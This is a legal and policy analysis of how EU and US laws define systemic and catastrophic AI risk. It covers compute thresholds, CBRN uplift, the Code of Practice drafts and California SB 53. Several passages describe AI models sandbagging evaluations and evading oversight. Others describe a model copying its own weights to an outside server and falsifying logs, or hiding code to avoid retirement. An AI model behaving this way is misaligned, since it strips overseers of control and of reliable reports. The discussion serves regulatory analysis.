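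Carey cites an estimate of about 25 models above the threshold in 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The European Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review" on its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

In the compromise that the Council of the EU circulated in November 2023, the presumption had two numerical thresholds, one for compute and one for business users. The final law keeps only the compute threshold and makes the number of users a criterion for designation. A popular model with modest training compute is therefore not classified as posing systemic risk unless the Commission designates it.

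Capability tests come closer to measuring what people fear. A drafter could write a rule covering any model that raised novices' success at a harmless laboratory exercise by, say, 10 percentage points. It would catch a capable model trained with little compute and leave out a large but harmless one. But even the laboratory trial of 2025 would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success, so a company could pass by running a small study. It would also have a reason not to push its model hard in the tests. The legislators conceded in Recital 111 that people might understand a model's full range of capabilities better only after its release.

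The Act's own capability test, by contrast, depends on whether a model is among the most advanced, not on whether it is dangerous. Carey calls the definition recursive. Hacker and colleagues call it a moving target, because a model can drop out of the most advanced group when better ones appear, even though its risks have not changed. The compute presumption limits this problem. A model's training compute never falls, so the provider of an ageing model would still have to persuade the Commission that the model no longer belonged in the class.

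If a law imposes duties only after actual harm, nobody has to predict anything. This approach would satisfy those who want proof of marginal risk before governments intervene, and it would spare companies whose models never hurt anyone. It can work for dangers that society survives. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that in July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. A law triggered by harm could have imposed duties on OpenAI from then on.

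For a biological weapon, though, the first incident might be the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent. Investigators might also struggle to establish what a model contributed if the attacker also used a textbook and a search engine. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a model to a jet engine that manufacturers can put into civilian or military aircraft, so the model may be risky before anyone knows how it will be used.

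The better criterion depends on the duty, as does the standard of evidence. Compute is good enough for deciding who has to run tests, because the main burden on a harmless model's provider is unnecessary testing, but it would be a bad reason to ban a model. The Act's drafters mostly followed this approach. They used compute for the presumption, allowed providers to rebut it with arguments about capability, and included harm in incident reporting. Designation is the weak point, because a dangerous model below the threshold may escape the duties unless its provider reports high-impact capabilities or the Commission notices it.

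### A protein model outside the definition

ESM3, a model for designing proteins, is a useful test case for the Act's scope. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, trained it on proteins' sequences, three-dimensional structures and biological functions. When a researcher gives it part of a protein, it can fill in the rest. It comes in three sizes, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters, and anyone can download an open version of the smallest.

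Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that models such as ESM3 should carry the duties in Article 55. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They describe these judgements as subjective and have not tested them in experiments. They cite other researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much to the risk in practice. Their argument is a reason to assess ESM3, but it does not show that the model provides uplift.

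Article 55 can apply only to general-purpose models. Under Article 3(63), such a model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and be suitable for building into other products. ESM3 clearly meets the last condition. For the others, Qureshi and colleagues' best evidence is Recital 98, which suggests treating a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, such as filling in missing parts. But Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as examples of flexible content and does not mention proteins.

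The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the definition more narrowly. As Qureshi and colleagues explain, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it used more than 10²³ FLOP in training and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The guidelines list models for chess, weather and physical systems as examples outside the definition. ESM3 neither reads nor writes human language. The guidelines aren't binding, but a company is unlikely to take on duties that the regulator says it doesn't have.

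Qureshi and colleagues say that even the smallest version used 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times what the guidelines require. This looks like a mistake, because they give it 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens. The standard approximation then gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a tenth of the guidelines' figure. The model would have had to go through its data about 165 times to reach 1.07 × 10²⁴. Their number fits the 98-billion-parameter version better, for which the formula gives 4.5 × 10²³. The smallest version, which is open and worries them most, therefore probably fails the guidelines' compute test as well as the language test, so removing the language test alone would not make it qualify.

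They also suggest that the Commission designate ESM3 under Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences. Hopkins made a similar point in Tech Policy Press in November 2025, contrasting the annex with the guidelines, which don't mention biological models. The annex's wording suggests that the drafters expected some general-purpose models to handle biological sequences. But Article 51 allows the Commission to designate only "a general-purpose AI model", so a model designated under the annex must still meet the definition in Article 3(63). Qureshi and colleagues accept this, and propose that the Commission first interpret generality more broadly.

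A court could accept that interpretation, since biologists treat predicting a protein's structure and inventing a new protein as distinct tasks. It could also decide that "general-purpose" means more than being useful throughout one field. The ordinary meaning favours the narrower interpretation, and Recital 98 cannot override it. If legislators want to cover models like ESM3, they would do better to amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. Even then, the usual safeguard of restricting access would do little about copies of the open version that people have already downloaded.

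### The dispute over "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it usually means that one failure may set off others until a whole system breaks down. The AI Act's definition depends much more on the capabilities of individual models. Hacker and colleagues object to this because older or smaller models can also do widespread harm, for example by producing sexual images of real people without their consent. They mainly criticize the requirement that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which they show can have three meanings.

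A risk "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models might mean a kind of risk that no other models pose. This reading would exclude CBRN risk altogether, because older models can also give some help with weapons, and it would contradict Recital 110. At the other extreme, a risk might be specific to any capability that advanced models have, even if older ones share it. The ability to write text would then be enough, so false statements or discrimination by ordinary chatbots could count as systemic risks.

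Hacker and colleagues reluctantly settle on an intermediate reading of the law, in which the most advanced models must make the risk significantly greater than less advanced ones do. They point out that Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities. This reading is the most convincing, but it has an odd consequence for weapons uplift. If 10 per cent of novices completed a laboratory exercise with the internet, 30 per cent with an older model and 32 per cent with the newest, the newest model's uplift over the internet would be 22 percentage points, which might be alarming. But its advantage over the older model would be only 2 points, so the risk might not be "specific" to the most advanced models.

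Researchers measuring uplift mostly use the internet as the baseline, but under this interpretation, the baseline is other AI models. A provider could therefore accept a study showing large uplift and still argue that the risk is not systemic because its competitors' older models are almost as dangerous.

The European Commission has softened the definition slightly in its published answers, which include risks from the most advanced models "at any given point in time" and from other models with an equivalent impact. Article 51 also allows designation on the basis of impact. But the definition still contains the words "specific to".

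The meaning of "significant impact on the Union market" is also disputed. It may refer only to economic effects, which would suit the Act's legal basis in the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader meaning, in which the market includes the laws and fundamental rights that shape it. The choice makes little difference for weapons, since a serious attack would disrupt trade as well as kill people. It matters more for discrimination, whose economic effects may be hard to trace. It could also matter for evasion of oversight, because misleading testers has no obvious effect on any market by itself.

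The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a model's reach or its foreseeable harm, so the Commission can rely on foreseeable harm when a model has too few users to have much reach. According to Mondaq, for example, Anthropic planned to restrict Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, to selected partners.

Theodoros Karathanasis, a legal researcher, worries that companies will exploit the overlap between "high-impact" and "significant impact". Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, a summary of his paper, gives the example of a provider arguing that a risk is significant but not systemic. Carey thinks there is a more basic problem, which is that the legislators used "systemic risk" to stand for their uncertainty about what these models might do and left the companies that build them to help decide what the term means.

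Carey is right that the compute threshold doesn't indicate which dangers legislators wanted to prevent. But uncertainty is also a reason to make companies investigate, and a closed list of dangers in Article 55 would have excluded any that researchers had not yet thought of. Hacker and colleagues make the more practical proposal to define systemic risk by the harm it could do and state separately which models the duties apply to. Legislators could then exempt small companies or models below a compute threshold without implying that the exempt models were harmless. A provider could also no longer argue that its model's uplift doesn't count because older models offer nearly as much.

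## Turning the law into specified risks: the drafts of the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice names CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as its four "specified systemic risks". The first two cover weapons uplift, evasion of oversight and autonomous replication. A company that signs the Code must assess all four risks for each of its models in the systemic-risk class, however the Act's words "specific to" are interpreted. It can therefore no longer argue that its model's weapons uplift doesn't count because older models offer nearly as much.

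Independent experts wrote the Code for the European Commission as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that product-safety laws like the AI Act usually leave the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. The Code is meant to fill in until there is a standard for general-purpose models. The Act's age makes such guidance more necessary. Brundage and Ball point out in *On the EU AI Code of Practice* that when the Commission began drafting the Act in 2021, "AI" mostly meant narrow systems, such as software that checks the quality of factory products.

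### The drafters and their deadlines

The Commission's AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. Nine of them wrote the rules on systemic risk, in three working groups. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the group on governance.

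The drafters held workshops with providers, met representatives of the member states and the Parliament, and took written comments. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) counts 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November 2024 and the second draft came out on 19 December, so the drafters had three weeks to read 354 submissions, or about 17 a day. They warned that if a passage had not changed, they might not have got to it yet.

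The drafters answered comments in short notes after the provisions. The notes often give "stakeholder feedback" as the reason for a change but don't name the stakeholders, so readers can't tell whether a company or a campaign group asked for it. Because the final text has no such notes, readers mostly have to infer the reasons for the last round of changes.

The Code was due by 2 May 2025. The drafters published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties for new models began to apply.

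### From six risks to four

The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first two drafts to 14 November and 19 December 2024. The third followed on 11 March 2025, according to LexisNexis (2025). The table shows what happened to the list of risks and the three categories.

| Text | Risks listed | CBRN | Evasion of oversight | Self-replication |
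|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | "Dual-use science risks" that enable weapons attacks | Not named | A dangerous capability |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | Adds lower barriers for malicious actors | An example of "loss of human oversight" | A capability |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Adds accidents and greater impact | Part of loss of control, and a capability | Part of loss of control, and a capability |
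| Final text, July 2025 | Four | Adds release, distribution and materials | A capability | A possible cause of loss of control, and a capability |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The drafters restored a comma missing from Recital 110, so the CBRN item covered the "acquisition" of weapons and not just of designs. Below the list, they asked readers what should make a risk count as systemic, so they had listed the risks before settling the criteria.

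The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) set out the criteria five weeks later. Some restated the Act's definition. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it would happen quickly, spread or be irreversible. The remaining criteria were practical ones, that a risk should appear in major international frameworks, that a provider should be able to assess it, and that existing work should show that someone had assessed at least part of it.

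These practical criteria favour dangers that companies already test for. That is partly sensible, since a duty to assess something nobody can measure would produce paperwork but no useful assessment. But the drafters' examples of international frameworks included the G7 code, which had taken much of its list from the companies' promises at the White House, and the interim scientific report, which Bengio had chaired. A risk could therefore qualify because the same companies and scientists had already named it. The drafters removed the practical criteria in March, explaining that such considerations might change or depend on the signatory.

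The second draft merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". Its notes do not explain why, but they state that capabilities "are not risks in themselves", and automating research is a capability rather than a harm.

The merger nevertheless dropped the first draft's concern that models doing AI research could greatly increase the pace of development. The nearest wording in the final text is "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems", which appears as a possible cause of people losing control. But if a model does most of a laboratory's research and stops whenever someone tells it to, nobody has lost control of it, however fast the research goes. The new wording does solve one problem with Recital 110, where "training other models" could cover a routine training run. The word "autonomously" excludes a run that engineers have ordered and supervise.

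In March the drafters changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control", after stakeholders told them the original label was clearer. The ministers in Seoul had avoided the phrase "loss of control".

### Why discrimination left the list

In March, the European Commission's third draft also moved large-scale discrimination from the main list to a group of risks for "potential consideration", which included privacy, the environment and child sexual abuse material. In December the drafters had narrowed the category to illegal discrimination that resulted from a model's own propensities, excluding deliberate misuse.

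The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected within a week. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), it pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and that Recital 110 names discrimination and privacy. Civil society groups added in a joint letter that month, published by CDT (2025), that the draft departed from the International Scientific Report and would be a poor model for later standards.

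The drafters gave two reasons for the change. First, they wanted to concentrate on risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. This is a fair reading of the Act, since an old model that sorts job applications may discriminate as much as the newest one. Second, they said that other parts of the Act and other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, deal better with risks such as discrimination. This reason is weaker, because other laws also prohibit biological weapons and nobody proposed leaving those out of the Code.

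The final text partly accommodates the rights groups. When a signatory lists the risks its model might pose, it must now draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination and privacy. It must then analyse the list and report how it did so. It may still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but it can't conclude this about any of the four specified risks.

Manipulation stayed on the list, but its definition narrowed. The first draft, from November, included loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge", which would probably have covered a chatbot that makes everyone's essays sound alike. The final version, from July, concerns strategic attempts to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, and probably excludes such a chatbot.

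### Reading Appendix 1

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains the final safety rules. Its Appendix 1 lists the sources of risk separately from the risks themselves. Part 1.3.1 lists capabilities that may give rise to a systemic risk, including "capabilities to evade human oversight" and "to self-replicate". Part 1.4 lists the four specified risks, which trigger the full assessment, whereas the capabilities are only something to consider.

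Self-replication appears in both places. In part 1.4, loss of control means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the risk "may emerge from" self-replication, deception, power-seeking and several other causes. Replication alone therefore doesn't amount to loss of control. If a model copied itself to a second server without permission, but both copies stopped when an engineer told them to, the Seoul ministers' wording would arguably cover the incident. Under the Code, the incident would be evidence about a possible cause of loss of control, and the company would still have to ask whether its engineers could have lost the ability to stop the copies.

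Evasion of oversight, by contrast, was in the third draft's description of loss of control, but the final text mentions it only among the capabilities. The change may matter little, because the description still includes "deception". The third draft's glossary defined deception to include sandbagging, where a model notices that it is being evaluated and underperforms. If the word keeps that meaning, the final text still covers sandbagging. But a model can evade oversight without deceiving anyone, for instance by openly switching off the software that records its actions. A company would have to fit that case under power-seeking or the general wording about losing the ability to direct a model.

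Evasion also appears in the glossary, where Samwald and colleagues explain what makes an evaluation's results trustworthy. One of their examples is using techniques to measure or reduce a model's ability to evade oversight. These techniques also help protect the tests for weapons and replication, so including evasion here is probably more useful than listing it as a danger.

The earlier drafts also tied loss of control to its consequences. The second draft referred to threats to public safety and the third to "large-scale safety or security threats", but the final definition mentions no consequences. Taken alone, it would cover a model that briefly ignores a shutdown command in a sealed laboratory. However, in a clause some thirty pages earlier, signatories agree to interpret Appendix 1, in cases of doubt, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic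 risk, so the scale of the harm still matters.

### The two halves of the CBRN definition

The final text defines CBRN risk as the risk of enabling attacks or accidents. A model might do this by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors or by significantly increasing the harm they could cause. The first of these is uplift as most researchers measure it, when they test whether more people succeed with a model's help.

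The second half, which the drafters added in March, concerns people who might have succeeded anyway. Suppose a skilled group has a 10 per cent chance of carrying out an attack that would kill 100 people. If a model leaves the chance unchanged but raises the number of deaths to 200, the uplift in success rate is zero. The expected number of deaths still doubles:

without the model: 0.10 × 100 = 10
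with the model: 0.10 × 200 = 20

A trial that recruits novices and counts how many finish a laboratory task can't detect this, so a signatory that relied on such trials alone would have tested only half of the definition. The word "accidents", also new in March, extends the definition to cover people who mean no harm, such as a researcher who follows a model's mistaken advice and releases something dangerous. Uplift studies look instead for harm that results from correct advice.

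"Malicious actors" is also broader than the Seoul ministers' "non-state actors", since it doesn't exclude a government's weapons programme. Under the glossary, anything that follows "including" is a minimum, so a signatory can't assume that lower barriers and greater impact are the only ways to enable an attack.

The drafters left both "significantly" and the baseline undefined. They were more precise in the rules on protecting a model from theft, where they defined outside attackers who don't work for a state as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. If they had also specified the budget, training and internet access of the person whom a model might help with a weapon, results from different companies would have been much easier to compare.

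### What a signatory must do

For each risk on the specified list, a signatory works through the same steps before putting a model on the market. The signatory first writes scenarios in which the harm might happen. For loss of control, one scenario might be that a model writing code for its developer hides a change that keeps the model running after the engineers retire it.

The company then gathers evidence that does not depend on the particular model, such as past incidents, published research and expert interviews. It evaluates the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code gives question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples, and requires some open-ended testing for behaviour nobody predicted. The company uses this evidence to estimate how likely and severe the harm is. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate", so a company can avoid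 guessing how many people would attempt an attack.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users find a way around its safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

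Possible safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering requests and giving access only to vetted users. The security rules also bear directly on replication, because they require protection against "insider threats", which the glossary defines to include a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. A company is exempt from the security rules if its model is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

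The company reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

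A company can skip the external access if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. In March the drafters worried that a broad version of this exception could become a big loophole, and asked for critical comments. The final version sets several conditions, including that the model's benchmark scores be no higher than the reference model's. But a model that was on the market before the Code can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

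The evidence for several of these risks was incomplete when the drafters finished, so they had signatories recognise the precautionary principle. Under this principle, a company should consider where capabilities are heading as well as what the latest model can do. This is a reasonable basis for a duty to test. It is less helpful for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, because the company must then judge how much weight to give a danger that no test has yet shown.

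### Turning loss of control into a tier

The company also chooses where its tiers begin. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised the December text for being ambiguous and leaving companies wide discretion. In that text, the drafters asked for tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. They dropped the phrase less than three months later because it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define tiers in different ways.

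A common scale would have been a step towards the shared thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. Without one, two signatories can test similar models for the same specified risk and reach incompatible results, each correct under that signatory's own tiers. The drafters' reason for not setting a scale is understandable, since there was no agreed unit for measuring loss of control. But they could still have asked every signatory to run one shared test and report the score alongside its own tiers.

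The performance indicators were removed at the same time. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100 per cent. Little was lost, because a company could have met that target more easily by identifying fewer risks.

The third draft gives an example of a risk tier for loss of control, which the drafters offered to show the structure, not as a recommendation. A model reaches this tier when it "sabotages the development and use of future models" by corrupting their training data and planting hidden weaknesses in code. The example is concrete, but it describes behaviour rather than capability. Under the final text, a company would have to restate it in terms of capability, such as the share of attempts in which the model, when testers instruct it to, plants a weakness that human reviewers miss.

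Suppose a company sets that tier at 5 per cent. If the model never succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 50 failures this is 5.8 per cent, so the company can't yet rule out that the model has reached the tier. It needs 59 failures to bring the figure just below 5 per cent, and more for a safety margin. The calculation also holds only if the model is trying, because a model that deliberately failed 59 times would get the same result as one that lacks the ability.

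The frameworks that two signatories published in early 2025, before the Code was final, show how much such choices can differ. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has levels for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control if no further safeguards were added. This is close to evasion of oversight. Testers can measure both abilities, but the company still has to judge when they together pose a threat.

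OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has no tier for evasion of oversight or autonomous replication. It lists autonomous replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards only as "research categories" for study. The nearest tier is for AI self-improvement, where a model counts as "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers in 2024. This measures how much a model speeds up research, which is closer to a risk that the Code's drafters merged into loss of control than to loss of control itself. The final Code requires a tier for loss of control, so the self-improvement tier would probably not be enough by itself.

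Smaller companies can start from a template, the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer and left some sections as placeholders. It is based mainly on the Code and partly on a survey of policies that companies had already published, so a new signatory that fills it in may adopt other companies' choices along with those in the Code.

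### Who signed

The companies that signed the full Code include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. In July 2025 Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Kaplan had a point about some of the details. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not require them to give outsiders free access to a version with few safeguards. But a detailed code will always contain things that a short article does not, and a company that dislikes a measure can decline to sign and propose another way to comply. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to accept, because a company outside the Code has less guidance on what the Commission will consider adequate.

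In a December 2024 note to the second draft, the AI Office said that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code, and that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines instead. The list stayed in the Code. Meta didn't sign, so if the Commission wanted to fine it for failing to assess loss of control, the Commission would have to argue from the Act and its recitals that loss of control is a systemic risk.

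## Writing the categories into statutory definitions: the United States and other countries

California's 2025 law on advanced AI names weapons and evasion of control in the definition on which a developer's duties depend. The state's attorney general would therefore have an easier task than the European Commission has with Meta, because nobody has to argue from a recital that the law covers these dangers. American drafters have mostly worked this way since 2023. Naming the dangers in the definition settles which ones count, but it also lets a company's lawyers use every qualifying word to exclude a case.

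### The executive order's definition

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

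The word "non-experts" specified whose abilities evaluators should measure, which Recital 110 does not. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so evaluators would have had to judge it without them. The wording on evasion was narrower and covered only deception or obfuscation, so it would not have applied to a model that openly switched off its monitoring software.

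Replication appeared in the order's reporting rules rather than among the examples. The rules required developers to give the federal government their test results on several subjects, including "self-replication or propagation".

A company could not know whether its model met the definition until someone had tested it, so the order used training compute as a temporary substitute. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The largest version of ESM3, the protein model that probably falls outside the AI Act, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the lower threshold would have covered it.

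President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that his administration also proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Congress rejected. The states could therefore keep legislating, and California had already tried once.

### California's two bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047. According to a committee of the California State Assembly, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Its central term, "critical harm", included the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties", cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and equally destructive crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September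 2024. He objected that it regulated models by cost and size without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), replaces critical harm with "catastrophic risk", which has four parts:

1. There is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm.
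2. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property.
3. The harm arises from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The main duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their assessments when they release a model.

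The definition concerns future harm, so a developer has to consider weapons and loss of control before anyone dies. The legislature fixed how much harm must be at stake but did not specify how capable a model has to be before the risk becomes material. As under the EU Code, the company defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

California's list of dangers is also closed. The EU Code names large-scale manipulation as a systemic risk, but a California developer doesn't have to assess it as a catastrophic risk unless it could lead to mass harm in one of the listed ways. Adding a new danger to California's list would require an amendment, whereas the European Commission could argue that the term "systemic risk" already covers it.

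An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In the final law, a company only has to describe how it uses third parties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year and far below the EU's maximum.

### What "expert-level assistance" measures

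SB 53 doesn't define "expert-level assistance". The phrase could mean help as good as an expert would give, or help that enables a beginner to perform like an expert. The first interpretation fits the words better because "expert-level" describes the assistance rather than the recipient.

On that interpretation, "expert-level assistance" doesn't measure uplift. A model that gives a professional virologist excellent advice provides expert-level assistance even if he would have succeeded without it. A model might also help many beginners finish a laboratory exercise by patiently explaining basic technique, without giving any advice beyond the level of a competent student.

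The evidence for the two also differs. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, which suggests that it could give expert-level assistance on that task. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with access to leading models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without it. A regulator could therefore reasonably conclude that models offered expert-level assistance even if researchers had not yet shown that they helped beginners in a laboratory.

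California's definition includes the comparison that uplift requires by excluding risks that arise from information the public can already get, in much the same form, without using a foundation model. The exclusion covers information in a library or on an ordinary website, but not information available only from another company's chatbot. A provider in California therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to older models, though it might be able to under the AI Act's words "specific to".

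The exception protects only information. A model that combines facts from twenty papers into one working plan, or identifies the mistake in a failed experiment from a photograph, provides something that may not exist elsewhere in a similar form. Researchers who worry about newer models worry mostly about this kind of help, so the exception probably protects developers less than it first appears to.

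Two other phrases narrow the weapons item. "Creation or release" leaves out acquisition, which the Seoul ministers had included, so helping someone buy a finished weapon is not clearly covered. "Single incident" excludes harm spread over several attacks. If a model helped 30 people each kill two others with a chemical weapon, 60 people would die, but no incident would come near the threshold.

### Evading control, and the missing word "replication"

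The statute doesn't define "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" either. Unlike the executive order's phrase, this one does not require deception, so a model that openly ignored a command to stop could qualify. The phrase mentions control but not oversight, so it might not cover a model that carried out every instruction while hiding its activities from its monitors. SB 53 addresses that case elsewhere by requiring a large developer's framework to address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" when the company uses it internally.

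The words "or user" probably do not cover a model that refuses a user's request to write malicious software, as its developer trained it to do. "Evading" suggests more than refusing, and the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion would exclude nearly every refusal anyway. The words matter more for models that operate machinery. If a model kept a chemical plant running after the operators told it to stop, and an explosion killed 60 people, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had remained under the developer's control.

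SB 53 never mentions replication and has no special rule for it. The closest term is "exfiltration" of a model's weights, which means moving them out of where the developer keeps them. This covers a thief copying the file as well as a model copying itself, whether or not anyone runs the copy, so replication in the researchers' sense is only one kind of exfiltration.

### A copy on an outside server

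Suppose a large developer uses its newest frontier model internally to write code. One night the model copies its weights to a rented server outside the company's network and starts running there. It doesn't hide what it is doing. Engineers see the copy in the logs the next morning and delete it, and nobody is hurt.

The model has probably evaded its developer's control, although the company could argue that its engineers regained control within hours. Either way, a copy that ran harmlessly overnight doesn't by itself create a catastrophic risk, which also requires a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. If the model were also very good at cyberattacks, the incident might be evidence that a catastrophic risk already existed, and the company would have to address that risk under its framework.

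Whether the company must report the copy depends on the separate definition of a "critical safety incident". Exfiltration of the weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and loss of control counts only if it causes either. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, but there was no harm in this case.

The remaining kind of incident does not require an injury. It occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This definition does not cover the example, because the model in it did not deceive anyone.

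The event is therefore neither a catastrophic risk nor a reportable incident. Whether it is reportable depends on the phrase "results in death or bodily injury", and small changes to the facts can change the answer.

| Change to the facts | Must the developer report it? | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No | "results in death or bodily injury" |
| The model falsifies the logs to hide the copy | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | "deceptive techniques" |
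| It falsifies them in a test of whether it would do so | No | "designed to elicit this behavior" |
| The copy does $2 million of damage to another company's computers | No | "death or bodily injury", which leaves out property |
| The escape of the weights leads to one person's injury | Yes | "bodily injury" |

The exemption for tests is narrow because it covers only those designed to elicit deception. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, mention 19 events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during tests of capability, across ten evaluation runs at the UK AI Security Institute. If a model deceived its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the company could not easily claim that it had designed the test to elicit deception.

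The whistleblower part of SB 53 has its own definition of a critical safety incident, under which exfiltration does qualify if it damages property. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't change what the company must report. The mismatch between the two definitions may be left over from an earlier draft.

Companies must normally report a reportable incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every frontier developer has this duty, but only large ones face the civil penalty for breaching it.

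A large developer might have to disclose something about the copy even without a duty to report it. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If it promised in its published framework to tell the authorities about unauthorised copying, failing to do so would also break its separate duty to follow the framework. A company that made no such promise would be in a safer legal position, which unfortunately discourages developers from making one.

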